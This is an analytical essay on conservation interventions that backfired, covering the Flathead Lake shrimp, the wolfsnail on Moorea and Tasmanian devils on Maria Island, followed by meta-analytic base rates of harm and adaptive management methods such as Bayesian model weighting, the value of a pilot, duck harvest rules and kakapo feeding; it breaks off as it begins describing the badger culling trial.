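Several hundred eagles still passed through the area on migration but no longer stopped to feed, so the fall in their numbers is not a count of deaths. Spencer and colleagues feared that more young eagles would die in winter, but had no measurements of this. Grizzly bears, otters and many other animals had also fed on the salmon or their eggs, and most became much less common along the creek in autumn.

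The timing of the kokanee collapse is good evidence that the shrimp triggered it. The lake still held several hundred thousand adult kokanee in the mid-1980s, and they almost vanished within a few years of the shrimp becoming common. Other pressures may have made the population easier to destroy. Two hydroelectric dams had changed water levels and dried out some spawning grounds, and anglers often took half or more of the adult kokanee in a year. But the dams were more than 35 years old, and McDonald Creek was largely undisturbed.

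Lake trout may have eliminated the remaining kokanee. Managers had introduced these large predators 80 years earlier, but they had stayed scarce because their young found little to eat in deep water. *Long-term effects of a trophic cascade in a large lake ecosystem* reports that the shrimp supplied the missing food, after which lake trout came to dominate the fishery, kokanee disappeared, and the native bull trout and westslope cutthroat trout came under threat. It remains unclear how much of the kokanee's decline was due to hunger and how much to lake trout, but the shrimp led to both.

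The collapse came 12 years after the last stocking and six years after the shrimp reached the lake. By then managers had no practical way to remove such a small animal from 482 square kilometres of water. Spencer and colleagues thought the shrimp's decline after 1986 might allow a limited recovery of kokanee, although they knew of no lake where that had happened. The warnings had also come late. Stocking had brought few lasting benefits in Lake Tahoe and many other lakes, but researchers did not publish an account of Tahoe's vanishing water fleas until 1975, the year of the last stocking above Flathead Lake.

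The kokanee were themselves an introduced species. Managers had brought them to the lake in 1916, and they had replaced the native cutthroat trout as the main sport fish. Someone who cared only about native fish might have welcomed the kokanee's collapse if the shrimp had not also endangered the native trout.

### A predatory snail on Pacific islands

The giant African snail can grow to about 20 centimetres and eats many kinds of crops. After it spread through the Pacific, agricultural officials tried to control it with the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*), a predator from the south-eastern United States that tracks other snails by their slime. They released the wolfsnail in Hawaii in 1955, on Tahiti in 1974 and on neighbouring Moorea in 1977.

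The wolfsnail prefers small prey, and adult giant snails are too big for it to eat easily. The islands' forests held many species of native tree snail only a centimetre or two long, which the wolfsnail could reach because it climbs trees. The native snails also bred more slowly. A giant African snail can lay more than a hundred eggs at a time, while *Partula*, the main group of tree snails on Tahiti and Moorea, bear their young singly, so losses that barely affected the giant snails could wipe out the native ones. Young giant snails may also have made matters worse by feeding the predator after the native snails became scarce.

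The biologists Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson had long used Moorea's *Partula* to study evolution. In 1984 they reported that the wolfsnail was advancing across the island at about 1.2 kilometres a year and that the native snails were disappearing as it spread. They predicted that nearly all of Moorea's *Partula* would be extinct in the wild by 1986 or 1987, and a survey in 1987 found none alive. Trevor Coote and Éric Loève later reported that by 2003 only five of the 61 tree snail species native to the Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, were known to survive in the wild.

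The evidence that the predator caused the snails' disappearance is unusually clear on Moorea. Snails vanished from the areas it had invaded but survived in those it had not yet reached. This happened on one island within a few years, so a change in climate or a general loss of forest would not explain the pattern. The cause is harder to establish in Hawaii, because rats, shell collectors and forest clearing had already destroyed many native snails before 1955.

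It is still disputed whether the wolfsnail even controlled the pest. Giant snails became less common in some places after its release, and supporters of the programme took this as success. But giant snail numbers have also crashed in places without the wolfsnail, possibly because of disease.

Officials in French Polynesia had a warning that those in Hawaii had lacked. By 1974, the wolfsnail had lived in Hawaii for 19 years, and snail specialists had already objected in print that it endangered native species. The officials who released it were responsible for farming and sought benefits for fields and gardens, but the losses occurred in the forest.

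Nobody has found a way to remove the wolfsnail from a large island. Biologists collected some *Partula* before the last wild ones died, and zoos have bred them for decades. The last known *Partula turgida*, from the island of Raiatea, died in London Zoo in 1996. Since 2015 conservationists have returned captive-bred snails of other species to the islands and found some adults that were born in the wild, but the predators are still there.

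### Tasmanian devils on Maria Island

A contagious facial cancer had killed most of Tasmania's wild devils by the time officials considered Maria Island. The Save the Tasmanian Devil Program, run by the Australian and Tasmanian governments, wanted a healthy population somewhere the disease could not reach. It had rejected a plan to fence off the north-west corner of Tasmania. Its science manager explained that a single diseased devil getting through would have ruined the project, Tasmanian Times reported. The program released 28 devils on Maria Island in 2012 and 2013.

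The devils thrived, and by 2016 there were more than a hundred. Conservationists had also hoped the devils would suppress the feral cats and brushtail possums that preyed on the island's seabirds (Live Science, *Tasmanian devils wipe out colony of little penguins in major conservation backfire*).

That hope was partly right. Scoleri, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Conservation trade-offs*, measured predator activity and counted occupied burrows at colonies of short-tailed shearwaters, a burrowing seabird, from 2013 to 2016. As devils became more active, cats and possums became less active, and total predator activity fell. But the shearwaters kept declining, and within four years of the devils' arrival no burrows were occupied. Devils are larger than cats and can dig, so each visit did more damage. A manager who measured only predator activity would have concluded that the birds were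 safer.

In this case the indirect effect was beneficial, but the direct harm outweighed it. The sign was easier to predict than on Macquarie Island or at Flathead Lake, since one only had to know that devils eat ground-nesting birds. A 2011 report by Tasmania's own environment department predicted "a negative impact on little penguin and shearwater colonies", and conservation groups objected on the same grounds before the release.

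Little penguins disappeared too. The BBC's *Tasmanian devils devastate penguin population on Australian island* reported that the conservation group BirdLife Tasmania cited a government survey showing that a population of 3,000 breeding pairs in 2012 had gone. The group's Eric Woehler told Live Science that devils had eaten some of the penguins and the rest had abandoned the colony. *DNA metabarcoding reveals a broad dietary range for Tasmanian devils* found that penguins and shearwaters were both important in the devils' diet, though the method cannot distinguish birds that devils killed from those they scavenged. The shearwater colonies were already declining, so the devils may have hastened a loss that cats and possums had begun.

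How long the harm went unnoticed is disputed. Woehler said park staff had not monitored the penguins for 12 years, while the department replied that it continually monitored the devils and the programme's activities. Both statements are incomplete, because the diet study cites the programme's own unpublished surveys from 2016, which found both seabirds below detectable levels at two of the main colony sites. The programme therefore had evidence of severe harm within four years, about five years before the loss of the penguins made international news.

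Woehler also argued that the move had proved unnecessary, because research published in 2020 suggested that the cancer was spreading more slowly and that Tasmania's devils would probably survive it. This research is a reason to reconsider keeping devils on the island, but officials could not have known about it in 2012. It is fairer to criticize them for moving the devils when they already had a prediction of harm to the birds.

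The project has helped the devils. Hakai Magazine reports that the programme has made 11 further releases elsewhere in Tasmania and now uses wild-born animals from Maria Island, which are less used to traffic than captive-bred devils and more likely to survive. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether helping an endangered species justified losing local colonies of birds that live in many other places.

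This intervention looks the easiest of the four to reverse. Devils are large enough to catch, and managers already keep their numbers between 60 and 90. Woehler expects the birds to return if the devils leave, but nobody has tested this. The Tasmanian government has said that the island remains important to its programme.

### Warnings, delays and repairs

In three of the four cases, somebody foresaw at least part of the harm before the release or removal, but the warnings differed greatly in strength. The Maria Island report named the species that would suffer. The Macquarie plan had only one sentence about rabbits increasing, according to Bergstrom and colleagues, and focused more on the harm hungry cats would do to seabirds if managers controlled the rabbits alone. Warnings are also easier to find after a disaster. Critics must have objected to many projects that later went well, and cases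 chosen for their bad results cannot show how often such objections are right.

The delays in the table run from the intervention to clear evidence of serious harm, which often came well after the harm began.

| Case | Mechanism | Warning available | Delay | Reversibility | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie Island | Rabbits lost a predator as their virus control was failing | Brief mention in the 1996 plan | About 6 years | High for the pests, at a cost of over AU$24 million; skuas suffered in the process | How much of the damage to attribute to removing the cats |
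| Flathead Lake | Shrimp competed with kokanee and fed young lake trout | Failures elsewhere, mostly reported too late | 12 to 19 years from stocking; 6 from arrival | Very low | The share due to lake trout, dams and fishing |
| *Euglandina rosea* on Moorea | Predator attacked native snails instead of mainly the pest | Experience in Hawaii and published objections | About 7 years | Very low for the predator; partial for snails that zoos had saved | Whether the predator reduced the pest at all |
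| Maria Island | Devils ate seabirds, outweighing their suppression of cats and possums | Explicit government prediction in 2011 | About 4 years | Probably high for the devils; untested for the birds | Whether the benefit to devils justified the harm |

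## How often do conservation interventions do harm?

In the broadest review of the subject, about one conservation trial in three did worse than no action, although part of that third is probably due to chance. *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that tracked biodiversity over time and compared an intervention with an estimate of what would have happened without it. The search found 1,445 papers in English, of which 186 qualified. These contained 665 trials, where a trial is one measure in one study, such as the abundance of one species.

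| Result of the trial | Share |
|---|---|
| Improved, and did better than without action | 45.4% |
| Declined, but less than without action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |
| Improved, but less than without action | 11.6% |
| Declined, and did worse than without action | 20.6% |

Langhammer and colleagues stress the top two rows, which make up two thirds of the trials. The bottom two make up 32.2%, or 214 trials. In 77 of these, the species or habitat improved but would have improved more if left alone, so a manager with nothing to compare against would have called the work a success.

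The 32% of trials that found harm is not a clean measure of backfires. Only 1.8% of trials showed no difference, so trials seem to have been classified by the direction of the difference, however small. An intervention with no real effect would then be counted as harmful about half the time. If 40% of the trials had no real effect (an invented figure), they would account for 20 of the 32 percentage points, and the true rate of harm would be about 12%. Some of the harm also fell on species the interventions were not meant to help. In the United States, for example, herbicide sprayed on invasive plants damaged native wildflowers. Other trials were backfires in the strict sense. In India, for example, workers spread an invasive alga by pulling it off a reef.

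The average effect was positive and very large, at 3.24 standard deviations. It was largest for control of invasive and other problem species, at 7.07, and much smaller for protected areas, at 1.41. Even with such an average, interventions could easily have done harm in a large minority of trials.

More recent papers were more likely to report a benefit, but the year of publication explained only 3% of the variation between studies. Langhammer and colleagues suggest that managers may have learned from failures or had more money, and that newer studies often use more rigorous designs, which tend to find larger effects. If better designs are the reason, the trend is little evidence that conservation itself has improved.

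The median study covered 4.7 years. Clear evidence of serious harm took longer than that to appear on Macquarie Island, at Flathead Lake and on Moorea. However, Langhammer and colleagues found that longer studies were no more likely than shorter ones to show harm, which is some reassurance about slow effects in general.

### Seahorses in a protected area

One of the harmful cases they cite concerns White's seahorse, which lives only in estuaries along the coast of New South Wales, Australia. Researchers had proposed small no-fishing reserves to protect seahorses. Harasti, Martin-Smith and Gladstone (2014), in *Does a No-Take Marine Protected Area Benefit Seahorses?*, tested the idea at Port Stephens, where part of the bay has been closed to fishing since 1983. A diver searched two sites inside the reserve and two outside it for an hour each month from 2006 to 2009. The average count was 3.1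 seahorses inside and 18.8 outside. Seahorse predators, including octopuses and scorpionfish, averaged 11.4 per survey inside and 3.5 outside. People fish for several of these predators, so the ban probably let them multiply.

Nobody counted the seahorses before 1983, so the surveys show that numbers were lower in the reserve than in the rest of the bay, but they can't show whether numbers fell. Months with more predators had fewer seahorses (a correlation of −0.69), but this calculation pooled all four sites, so another difference between the reserve and the rest of the bay could have produced the correlation. Poor habitat is an unlikely explanation, because one of the reserve sites had the most suitable habitat of the four.

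A smaller study could easily have found the opposite sign. In January and February 2007 the diver saw no adult seahorses at one of the sites outside the reserve, although that site averaged about 17 over the four years. Anyone who compared the reserve with that site alone in those two months could have concluded that the fishing ban was working.

### Eradications on islands

The record looks far better for removing invasive mammals such as rats, goats and cats from islands. Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, combined published studies, databases and interviews with experts. They found that 596 populations of 236 native animal species had gained from 251 eradications, while eight populations of seven species had suffered lasting harm. The harmed share is

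8 ÷ (596 + 8) = 1.3%.

Jones and colleagues expect four of the eight to recover fully, which would bring the share down to 0.7%.

However, the two counts cover different kinds of population. The gains include 215 populations that people reintroduced after the eradication and 123 that returned without help. An eradication can harm only the animals already living on the island, so it is fairer to compare the 8 harmed populations with the 192 resident populations that grew or bred more successfully. On that basis, 8 of 200 populations, or 4%, were harmed.

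Even the 4% figure is not the chance that an eradication will harm a given population, because Jones and colleagues left out populations that showed no change. They did so because a lack of reported change might mean only that nobody had waited long enough to see one. They also left out plants, so their count of harms would not include the damage rabbits did to Macquarie Island's vegetation after the cats were gone.

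Monitoring is the larger problem. Jones and colleagues had evidence of a benefit for only 21 of the 107 highly threatened species on islands where managers had removed invasive mammals. They attribute the gap to poor monitoring and presume that the other species benefited too, but some might not have. If researchers were only a fifth as likely to record a harmed resident population as one that benefited, the true number of harmed populations would be 40 instead of eight, and their share would rise from 4% to 17%. Researchers could also be more likely to record harm than benefit, if harm to a rare bird attracts more attention than its slow recovery.

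Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands and reported a success rate of 88%. They counted an attempt as successful if the invasive species was gone, regardless of what happened to the native ones. According to *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, monitoring after eradication remains rare and usually covers only a few species.

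Surveying only the species that an intervention was meant to help can miss a serious problem. After managers removed the rats from Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, native trees recovered, but so did introduced coconut palms, whose seeds the rats had been eating. The palms make poor nesting habitat for seabirds. *An invasive appetite* puts the cost of controlling the palms at more than $2.2 million and notes that few studies have looked for this kind of effect.

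### Biological control

Biological control is the release of a pest's natural enemies, as with the rosy wolfsnail in Hawaii. The best long-run figures are for insects, mites and fungi released against weeds. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) traced 457 such agents released up to 2008 and found that 60 (13.1%) had attacked native or useful plants in the field. The rate was higher, 14 out of 67 (20.9%), among agents that had spread to other countries on their own or by accident.

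Until 1960, researchers either did no testing before a release or checked mainly that the agent would spare crops. From about 1990 they increasingly tested native plants as well. The rates of harm fell between these two periods:

| Measure | Until 1960 | 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked a non-target plant | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to such an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Agents that could live on a non-target plant indefinitely | 12% | 1% |

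The fall in the top row could be due to chance, since it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the other two falls are well supported. Better testing is a plausible cause, because researchers had never tested the affected plant in 58 of the 62 unpredicted attacks. Stricter import rules may also have kept out risky agents. Recent agents have had less time to cause trouble than those released before 1960, which makes the decline look larger than it is. However, Hinz and colleagues think that many early attacks went unrecorded, which would make the decline look smaller.

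Most of these attacks did little lasting damage. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded the harm done by 512 agents. They found no known harm from 91.6% and minor harm from 7.6%. Only four agents (0.8%) were known to have reduced a non-target plant's population. They concede that few programmes check for harm after a release, but argue that somebody would probably have noticed a plant population collapsing. That is plausible for a conspicuous cactus but less so for a scarce herb in a remote area. The count of minor harm depends on how hard people look. Hinz and colleagues, who also used theses, unpublished reports and personal communications, found 60 harmful agents to Suckling and Sforza's 43, although the two reviews also defined harm somewhat differently.

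The four worst agents show why a low rate of harm does not settle the sign of a whole programme. One is a cactus moth that officials released on Caribbean islands in 1957. It later reached Florida, where it threatens one of the rarest plants in North America, and dozens of other native cacti may be at risk as it spreads. The other three are beetles that attack native thistles. If each of the remaining 508 agents did one unit of good, the programme as a whole would do net harm once the four bad ones averaged more than

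508 ÷ 4 = 127

units of damage each. But many agents achieve nothing. In New Zealand only 24% gave a clear benefit, and if that were true everywhere the threshold would drop to about 30. Nobody has measured the gains and losses on a common scale, so the sum could come out either way. Suckling and Sforza are confident that it is positive, citing large savings on herbicides and the damage that weeds do if left alone.

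Figures for agents released against weeds do not apply to predators like the wolfsnail or to agents released against insects. Parasitoids are insects whose young develop inside or on other insects and kill them. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) examined 158 parasitoid species introduced since 1985. The share able to attack a whole family of insects or more fell from 50% in the first decade to 12% in the third. This is evidence of more careful selection, but it measures what the parasitoids can attack, not how much harm they did. *Exotic biological control agents* (Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, 2016) notes that little monitoring follows these releases and that indirect effects remain unpredictable.

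### Unpublished failures

Reviews can count only reported results, and there is direct evidence that journals favour positive ones. *How Effective Is Road Mitigation at Reducing Road-Kill?* combined 99 estimates of how well fences, crossings and similar measures protect animals from traffic. Among the 42 estimates from peer-reviewed publications, small, imprecise studies showed a strong tendency to report larger benefits than precise ones, probably because small studies with disappointing results were never published. The 57 estimates from other reports did not show this pattern.

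Elsewhere, failures are oddly absent from the evidence. *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates* reports that a panel of experts assessed ways of protecting primates and rated none as likely to be ineffective or harmful. It adds that failed projects are hard to publish in leading journals. *Systematic review of conservation interventions to promote voluntary behavior change* found no published negative results for some methods, such as demonstrations, and calls this alarming.

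Langhammer and colleagues checked for the same bias and judged it minimal. Their results were spread symmetrically around the average, and it would take roughly 1,280 missing results of zero effect (the "fail-safe" number) to make the overall benefit statistically insignificant. These checks support the claim that conservation works on average, but the share of trials that did harm is much less secure. It would rise from 32% to 50% if there were 237 unpublished trials that did worse than no action.

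### Base rates for a new kind of intervention

A base rate is the share of earlier cases that had a given result. For a new insect to be released against a weed, the recent record of similar insects is a reasonable place to start. For a new kind of intervention, it is harder to decide which earlier cases are similar enough to count, and the rates above run from 0.8% to 32%. Much of that spread comes from what the reviewers counted as harm. The 32% includes projects that did even slightly worse than no action, while the 0.8% includes only those that caused a lasting decline in another species.

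Even the worst of these figures is better than the 51/49 that Karnofsky thought too optimistic for AI safety projects. But Langhammer and colleagues measured selected outcomes, mostly over a few years, while Karnofsky was trying to count every consequence into the far future. The rate at which conservation interventions do harm by that broader measure is unknown too.

Evidence about a particular project should shift the estimate of harm away from the base rate. Suppose a manager starts at 32% and then receives a type of warning that comes three times as often before harmful projects as before good ones. The odds of harm rise from 32:68 to 96:68, a probability of 59%. The factor of three is only an assumption, however, because nobody knows the real figure for warnings about conservation projects.

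A short run of good results is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a new kind of intervention caused serious harm as often as weed agents have, in four cases out of 512, there would be an 85% chance that none of the first 20 attempts caused serious harm. Twenty attempts without a disaster are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

Established methods also have better records partly because people have dropped or corrected the ones that failed. Before 1960, 12% of the agents used to control weeds could live on plants they were not meant to attack. After decades of mistakes, that figure fell to 1%. The earlier figure is therefore a better guide to an untried intervention.

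## How can managers learn an intervention's sign while acting?

Managers with an untried intervention can wait for other people's results or produce their own. Adaptive management is a method for producing them, in which managers state rival predictions, act, monitor the result and revise the action. The ecologist C. S. Holling set out the method in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), which he edited. His colleague Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, developed the theory in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

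*Expect the Unexpected* (1979), the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis's summary of Holling's book, describes how environmental projects tended to go wrong. An agency reacted to an urgent problem, chose a programme based on poor information and invested so much in it that changing course became very hard. In Canada, insecticides saved forests from a caterpillar called the spruce budworm, but years of spraying left the forests more vulnerable to new outbreaks. Holling's group thought most results of such programmes were impossible to foresee, so it wanted agencies to budget for monitoring and correction from the start.

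### The cycle

Take the earlier example of removing a predator from an island with seabirds and rabbits, and suppose the island would keep 1,000 breeding pairs of seabirds if left alone. An adaptive manager would proceed as follows:

1. Choose an objective that somebody can count, here the number of breeding pairs.
2. Write down rival models. In model A the rabbits do little damage, and in model B they do more than the predator did.
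3. Derive a prediction from each. After ten years without the predator, A predicts 1,200 pairs and B predicts 800.
4. Give each model a weight, which is the probability that it is right, and use the weights to choose an action.
5. Act, and count the birds.
6. Raise the weight of the model that predicted the count better, and lower the other.
7. Choose the next action with the new weights, and go round again.

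Step 6 uses Bayes' rule. A model's new weight is proportional to

old weight × probability of the observed count if the model is right,

and the manager rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose both models start at 50%, and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 pairs. If the manager finds 1,100 pairs, that count is 2.7 times as likely under A as under B, and A's weight rises to 73%.

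At equal weights, the removal had an expected effect of zero. What the manager stood to learn was the only reason to begin.

### Passive and active learning

In passive adaptive management, managers choose whatever looks best under the current weights and learn as a by-product. In active adaptive management, they choose actions partly to learn from the results, and may accept a worse result now to get a better one later. *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) describes policies that "in part provide products and in part are experiments".

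*Accumulating evidence in ecology* shows how drastic the most informative action can be. In its example, a species lives at 40 of 50 sites. Ecologists don't know whether it dies out at 10% or 30% of occupied sites in each period, or whether it colonises 30% or 40% of empty ones. They can leave the sites alone or eradicate the species from 20 of them. Leaving the sites alone keeps ten empty, where the two colonisation rates predict three and four new arrivals, which are hard to tell apart. Eradication raises the number of empty sites to 30, and the predictions become nine and twelve. If the ecologists are already fairly sure of the extinction rate, they often learn more by eradicating. The calculation assigns no value to the species, though, and few conservation managers would accept losing it from 20 sites.

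Passive learning is cheaper but often slower, partly because managers adjust their actions to the state of the system. If they allow more hunting whenever ducks are plentiful, they will struggle to separate the effects of hunting from those of crowding.

### What is a pilot worth?

Suppose an action yields +10 if one model is true and −10 if the other is, and the good model has a probability of 0.55. Doing nothing yields 0. Acting now is worth

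0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = +1.

A manager who could learn for certain which model was true would act only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Perfect information therefore adds 4.5, so no study of the question is worth more than that.

Now suppose a pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever model is true. It will give a good result with probability

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53.

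After a good result, the probability of the good model rises to 0.44/0.53, or 83%, and acting is worth about +6.6. After a bad result it falls to 0.11/0.47, or 23%, and the manager does nothing. The expected value with the pilot is

0.55 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.45 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 − 0.9 = 3.5.

The pilot adds 2.5 to the value of acting at once, so it is worth running if its drawbacks, including any delay or harm it causes, subtract less than that.

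The same pilot is worth more or less depending on the odds beforehand:

| Probability of the good model | Best value without the pilot | Value with the pilot | Worth of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |

The pilot is worth most at even odds, when its result is most likely to save the manager from a mistake. At an 80% chance of benefit it is worth nothing, since even a bad result would only bring the odds down to even. At Karnofsky and Wiblin's 51/49, acting at once would be worth 0.2 and a pilot this good would add 2.9, though it may not be possible to design one.

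The top row shows the main weakness of passive learning when the sign is uncertain. A passive manager who gives the good model a 45% probability does nothing, so they see no results and may never revise that estimate. An active manager runs the pilot and expects to gain 2.5 minus the pilot's cost.

A pilot's value depends on its accuracy. If the odds on the intervention's sign are 55/45, a pilot that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing. The pilot must also be accurate about the final effect, which may differ from the early one. If the harm to the island's birds took more than five years to show, a three-year pilot would be worthless, however carefully people counted the birds.

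### Duck hunting in the United States

The method's best-known use is setting the rules for duck hunting. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Americans argued over whether limits on shooting mallards should be strict or generous, and decades of statistical studies failed to settle how much hunting reduced the population. In 1995 the federal government adopted a procedure that could work without settling that question.

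The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the procedure. The objective for mallards that breed in the middle of the continent is to maximise the number shot over the long term, which requires keeping the population healthy. The Service chooses among liberal, moderate and restrictive packages of hunting rules, or closes the season. Aerial surveys count the ducks and their breeding ponds, and a computer finds the best option for each combination of ducks, ponds and model weights.

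Until recently there were four models, one for each combination of answers to two disputed questions. The first was whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning each duck shot is one more death, or compensatory, meaning fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters kill some. The second was whether breeding success falls strongly or weakly as the population grows. A restriction on hunting could have either sign under these models. If hunting deaths are compensatory, hunters shoot fewer ducks and the population is no larger. If they are additive and the population is low, the restriction can increase the number of ducks available to hunters later.

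The four models started with equal weights. The totals for the two better-supported hypotheses then moved like this:

| Year | Weak effect of population size on breeding | Additive hunting deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2003 | 91% | 58% |
| 2007 | 90% | 60% |
| 2019 | Over 99% | 72% |

The breeding question was nearly settled, but progress on the hunting question was slow. In 2007 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still called the evidence for additive deaths "equivocal". More than two decades of national monitoring moved the probability from 50% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6, while one good result from the pilot in the worked example would multiply them by 4. One reason for the slow progress is that the Service updated the weights using only the total number of ducks, which combines changes in survival and breeding.

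The pandemic cancelled the main surveys in 2020 and 2021, so the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service could not update the weights. In 2022 it replaced the four models with one that it refits annually, using population counts, the ages of ducks that hunters shoot, and leg bands recovered from dead birds. The new model allows for hunting deaths that only partly add to natural deaths. Under liberal rules, hunters are expected to kill about 14% of adult males, including birds they fail to retrieve. The 2024 estimates imply that this lowers the males' annual survival from about 76% to 69%. If every hunting death were additional, survival would fall to 66%, so roughly two thirds of them appear to be.

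The Service itself describes the learning as passive. It recommended the liberal package for 2025 in all four regions it manages, as it had for 2022. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports a steep fall in mallard numbers, yet the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, in its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, expects liberal rules again for 2027–28 and attributes the decline to drought and lost habitat. That explanation may well be right, but a long run of nearly identical rules gives the Service little chance to see what different ones would do.

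### Feeding the kakapo

The kakapo is a flightless parrot from New Zealand, and by the mid-1990s only about 50 were known to survive. It breeds once every few years, when certain trees produce a heavy crop of fruit. From 1989 conservation staff gave some of the birds extra food, hoping that more females would breed and raise chicks. Mick Clout, Graeme Elliott and Bruce Robertson reported in 2002 that well-fed mothers had produced mostly sons.

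This was a serious problem, because one male can father many chicks and the number of females limits how fast the population can grow. Suppose feeding raises the number of chicks from ten to twelve but cuts the share of females from half to a third. The number of daughters falls from five to four, so feeding has backfired, but a manager who counts only chicks would conclude that it worked.

Evolutionary theory offered an explanation. Male kakapo compete for mates at display grounds, where a few win most matings. A strong son may therefore leave far more offspring than a daughter, while a weak son may leave none. Natural selection should favour mothers who have more sons when they are in good condition and more daughters when they are not. The theory also suggested helping thin females without fattening the rest as a remedy.

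Before the 2002 breeding season, staff limited the extra food to females under 1.5 kilograms. Robertson and colleagues reported in 2006 that the sex ratio of the new chicks was close to even. The result fits the theory, but it came from a single season with about two dozen surviving chicks. If each chick still had a two-thirds chance of being male, a group of 24 would have 12 or fewer males about one time in fifteen. Conditions also differ between breeding years, so the change in feeding may not explain the whole improvement.

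### Conditions for learning

Adaptive management can detect harm only to things that someone has decided to measure. The kakapo team could correct its mistake because it recorded the sex of its chicks. If it had counted only living birds, it might have missed the shortage of females for years. On Maria Island, counting devils could not show managers what was happening to the penguins.

Results must also arrive in time to affect a decision. Duck managers get a new count in most years. Kakapo managers may wait several years for the next group of chicks, and 13 years passed between the first feeding and the first season under the new rule. At Flathead Lake, the result came too late to change anything.

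Williams and Brown (2018) point out in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* that resolving an uncertainty has little practical value if every rival model predicts the same outcome. The models should also imply different actions. If a liberal hunting season is best under every model when there are ten million mallards, learning which model is right won't change the rules that year.

Finally, managers need the freedom to act on what they learn. Engineers in South Carolina diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor, partly to flush out silt. According to IIASA, the diversion trapped the silt instead and raised the cost of dredging. But it also generated electricity, which made it politically impractical to send the river back. Physical limits can be stricter than political ones, since no later adjustment can restore an extinct species.

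### When every model is wrong

Bayes' rule compares the models with one another, so one of them can gain weight even when all are bad. In the island example, model A predicts 1,200 pairs and model B predicts 800. If a disease that neither model includes kills every bird, the count of zero is about 22,000 times as likely under B as under A, because 800 is closer to zero. B's weight rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, and the manager becomes almost certain that removing the predator backfired, although the disease, not the rabbits, killed the birds.

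As a precaution, managers can keep some weight for the possibility that no model in the set is right. If the manager had reserved 5% for "something else" and treated any count from 0 to 2,500 as equally likely in that case, a count of zero would have raised that 5% to 98%, while a count of 1,100 pairs, as in the first example, would have lowered it to about 2%. The precaution does little harm when the models are good, but the manager can't learn from it what the "something else" is.

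There were similar warning signs in the mallard models. All four underpredicted the population's growth between 1998 and 1999, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took as a possible sign that they lacked some important factor. In 2002 the agency corrected the estimated growth rates for the opposite error, an upward bias of 11%, and began to allow for more sources of prediction error when updating the models' weights (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2002).

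*A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* (Koons, Riecke and colleagues, 2022) compared the models' one-year-ahead forecasts of the mallard count from 1996 to 2019 with those of a much simpler rule, that next year's population will equal this year's. The simple rule's typical error was as small as that of the top-weighted model, and its bias was less than a sixth as large. The official models had tended to predict too few ducks. The leading model's 72% weight reflected only how well it had predicted relative to the three others, so it was not evidence that the model described mallards well.

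Koons and colleagues also suspect that the support for additive hunting deaths is partly an artefact. Hunting rates rise and fall with the number of ducks, and the four models left out any effect of crowding on survival, so they may have attributed deaths caused by crowding to hunting. The survival equation in the model adopted in 2022 has no term for crowding either, so its estimate that two thirds of hunting deaths are additive may have the same flaw.

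The simple rule can't replace the official models because it has no term for hunting, so managers can't use it to choose between a liberal season and a restrictive one. Koons and colleagues propose it as a benchmark and say managers should look for new models if the official ones do no better. *Accumulating evidence in ecology* adds that weights that keep rising and falling, instead of settling on one model, are another warning sign. Williams and Brown call this kind of revision double-loop learning, in which managers reconsider the objective, the available actions and the models, as well as the weights. Bayes' rule isn't enough for this, because it can only redistribute belief among models already written down.

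## What did managers find when they tested interventions in the field?

The pilot in the earlier worked example gave the right answer 80% of the time. Nobody can give such a figure for a real trial, and experts may still disagree about its findings decades after it ends. Britain's Randomised Badger Culling Trial ran from 1998 to 2005 and cost about £49 million, according to *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues, 2024). Statisticians were still publishing rival analyses of its data in 2025.

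### The badger trial

Bovine tuberculosis is a bacterial disease of cattle that also infects badgers. The British government began killing badgers in 1973 to protect cattle. Many conservation projects likewise reduce one species to help another. *Mycobacterium bovis*, a review of the bacterium responsible, explains that trials up to the mid-1990s lacked controls and were too small to give clear answers.

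The new trial used thirty areas of about 100 square kilometres each, all with a lot of tuberculosis in cattle. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, describe how its designers arranged the areas in ten groups of three, called triplets. Within each triplet, a random draw in front of an independent witness gave each area one of three treatments:

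- widespread culling, in which teams killed as many badgers as they could and returned about once a year
- local culling, which took place only after an outbreak in a cattle herd
- no culling

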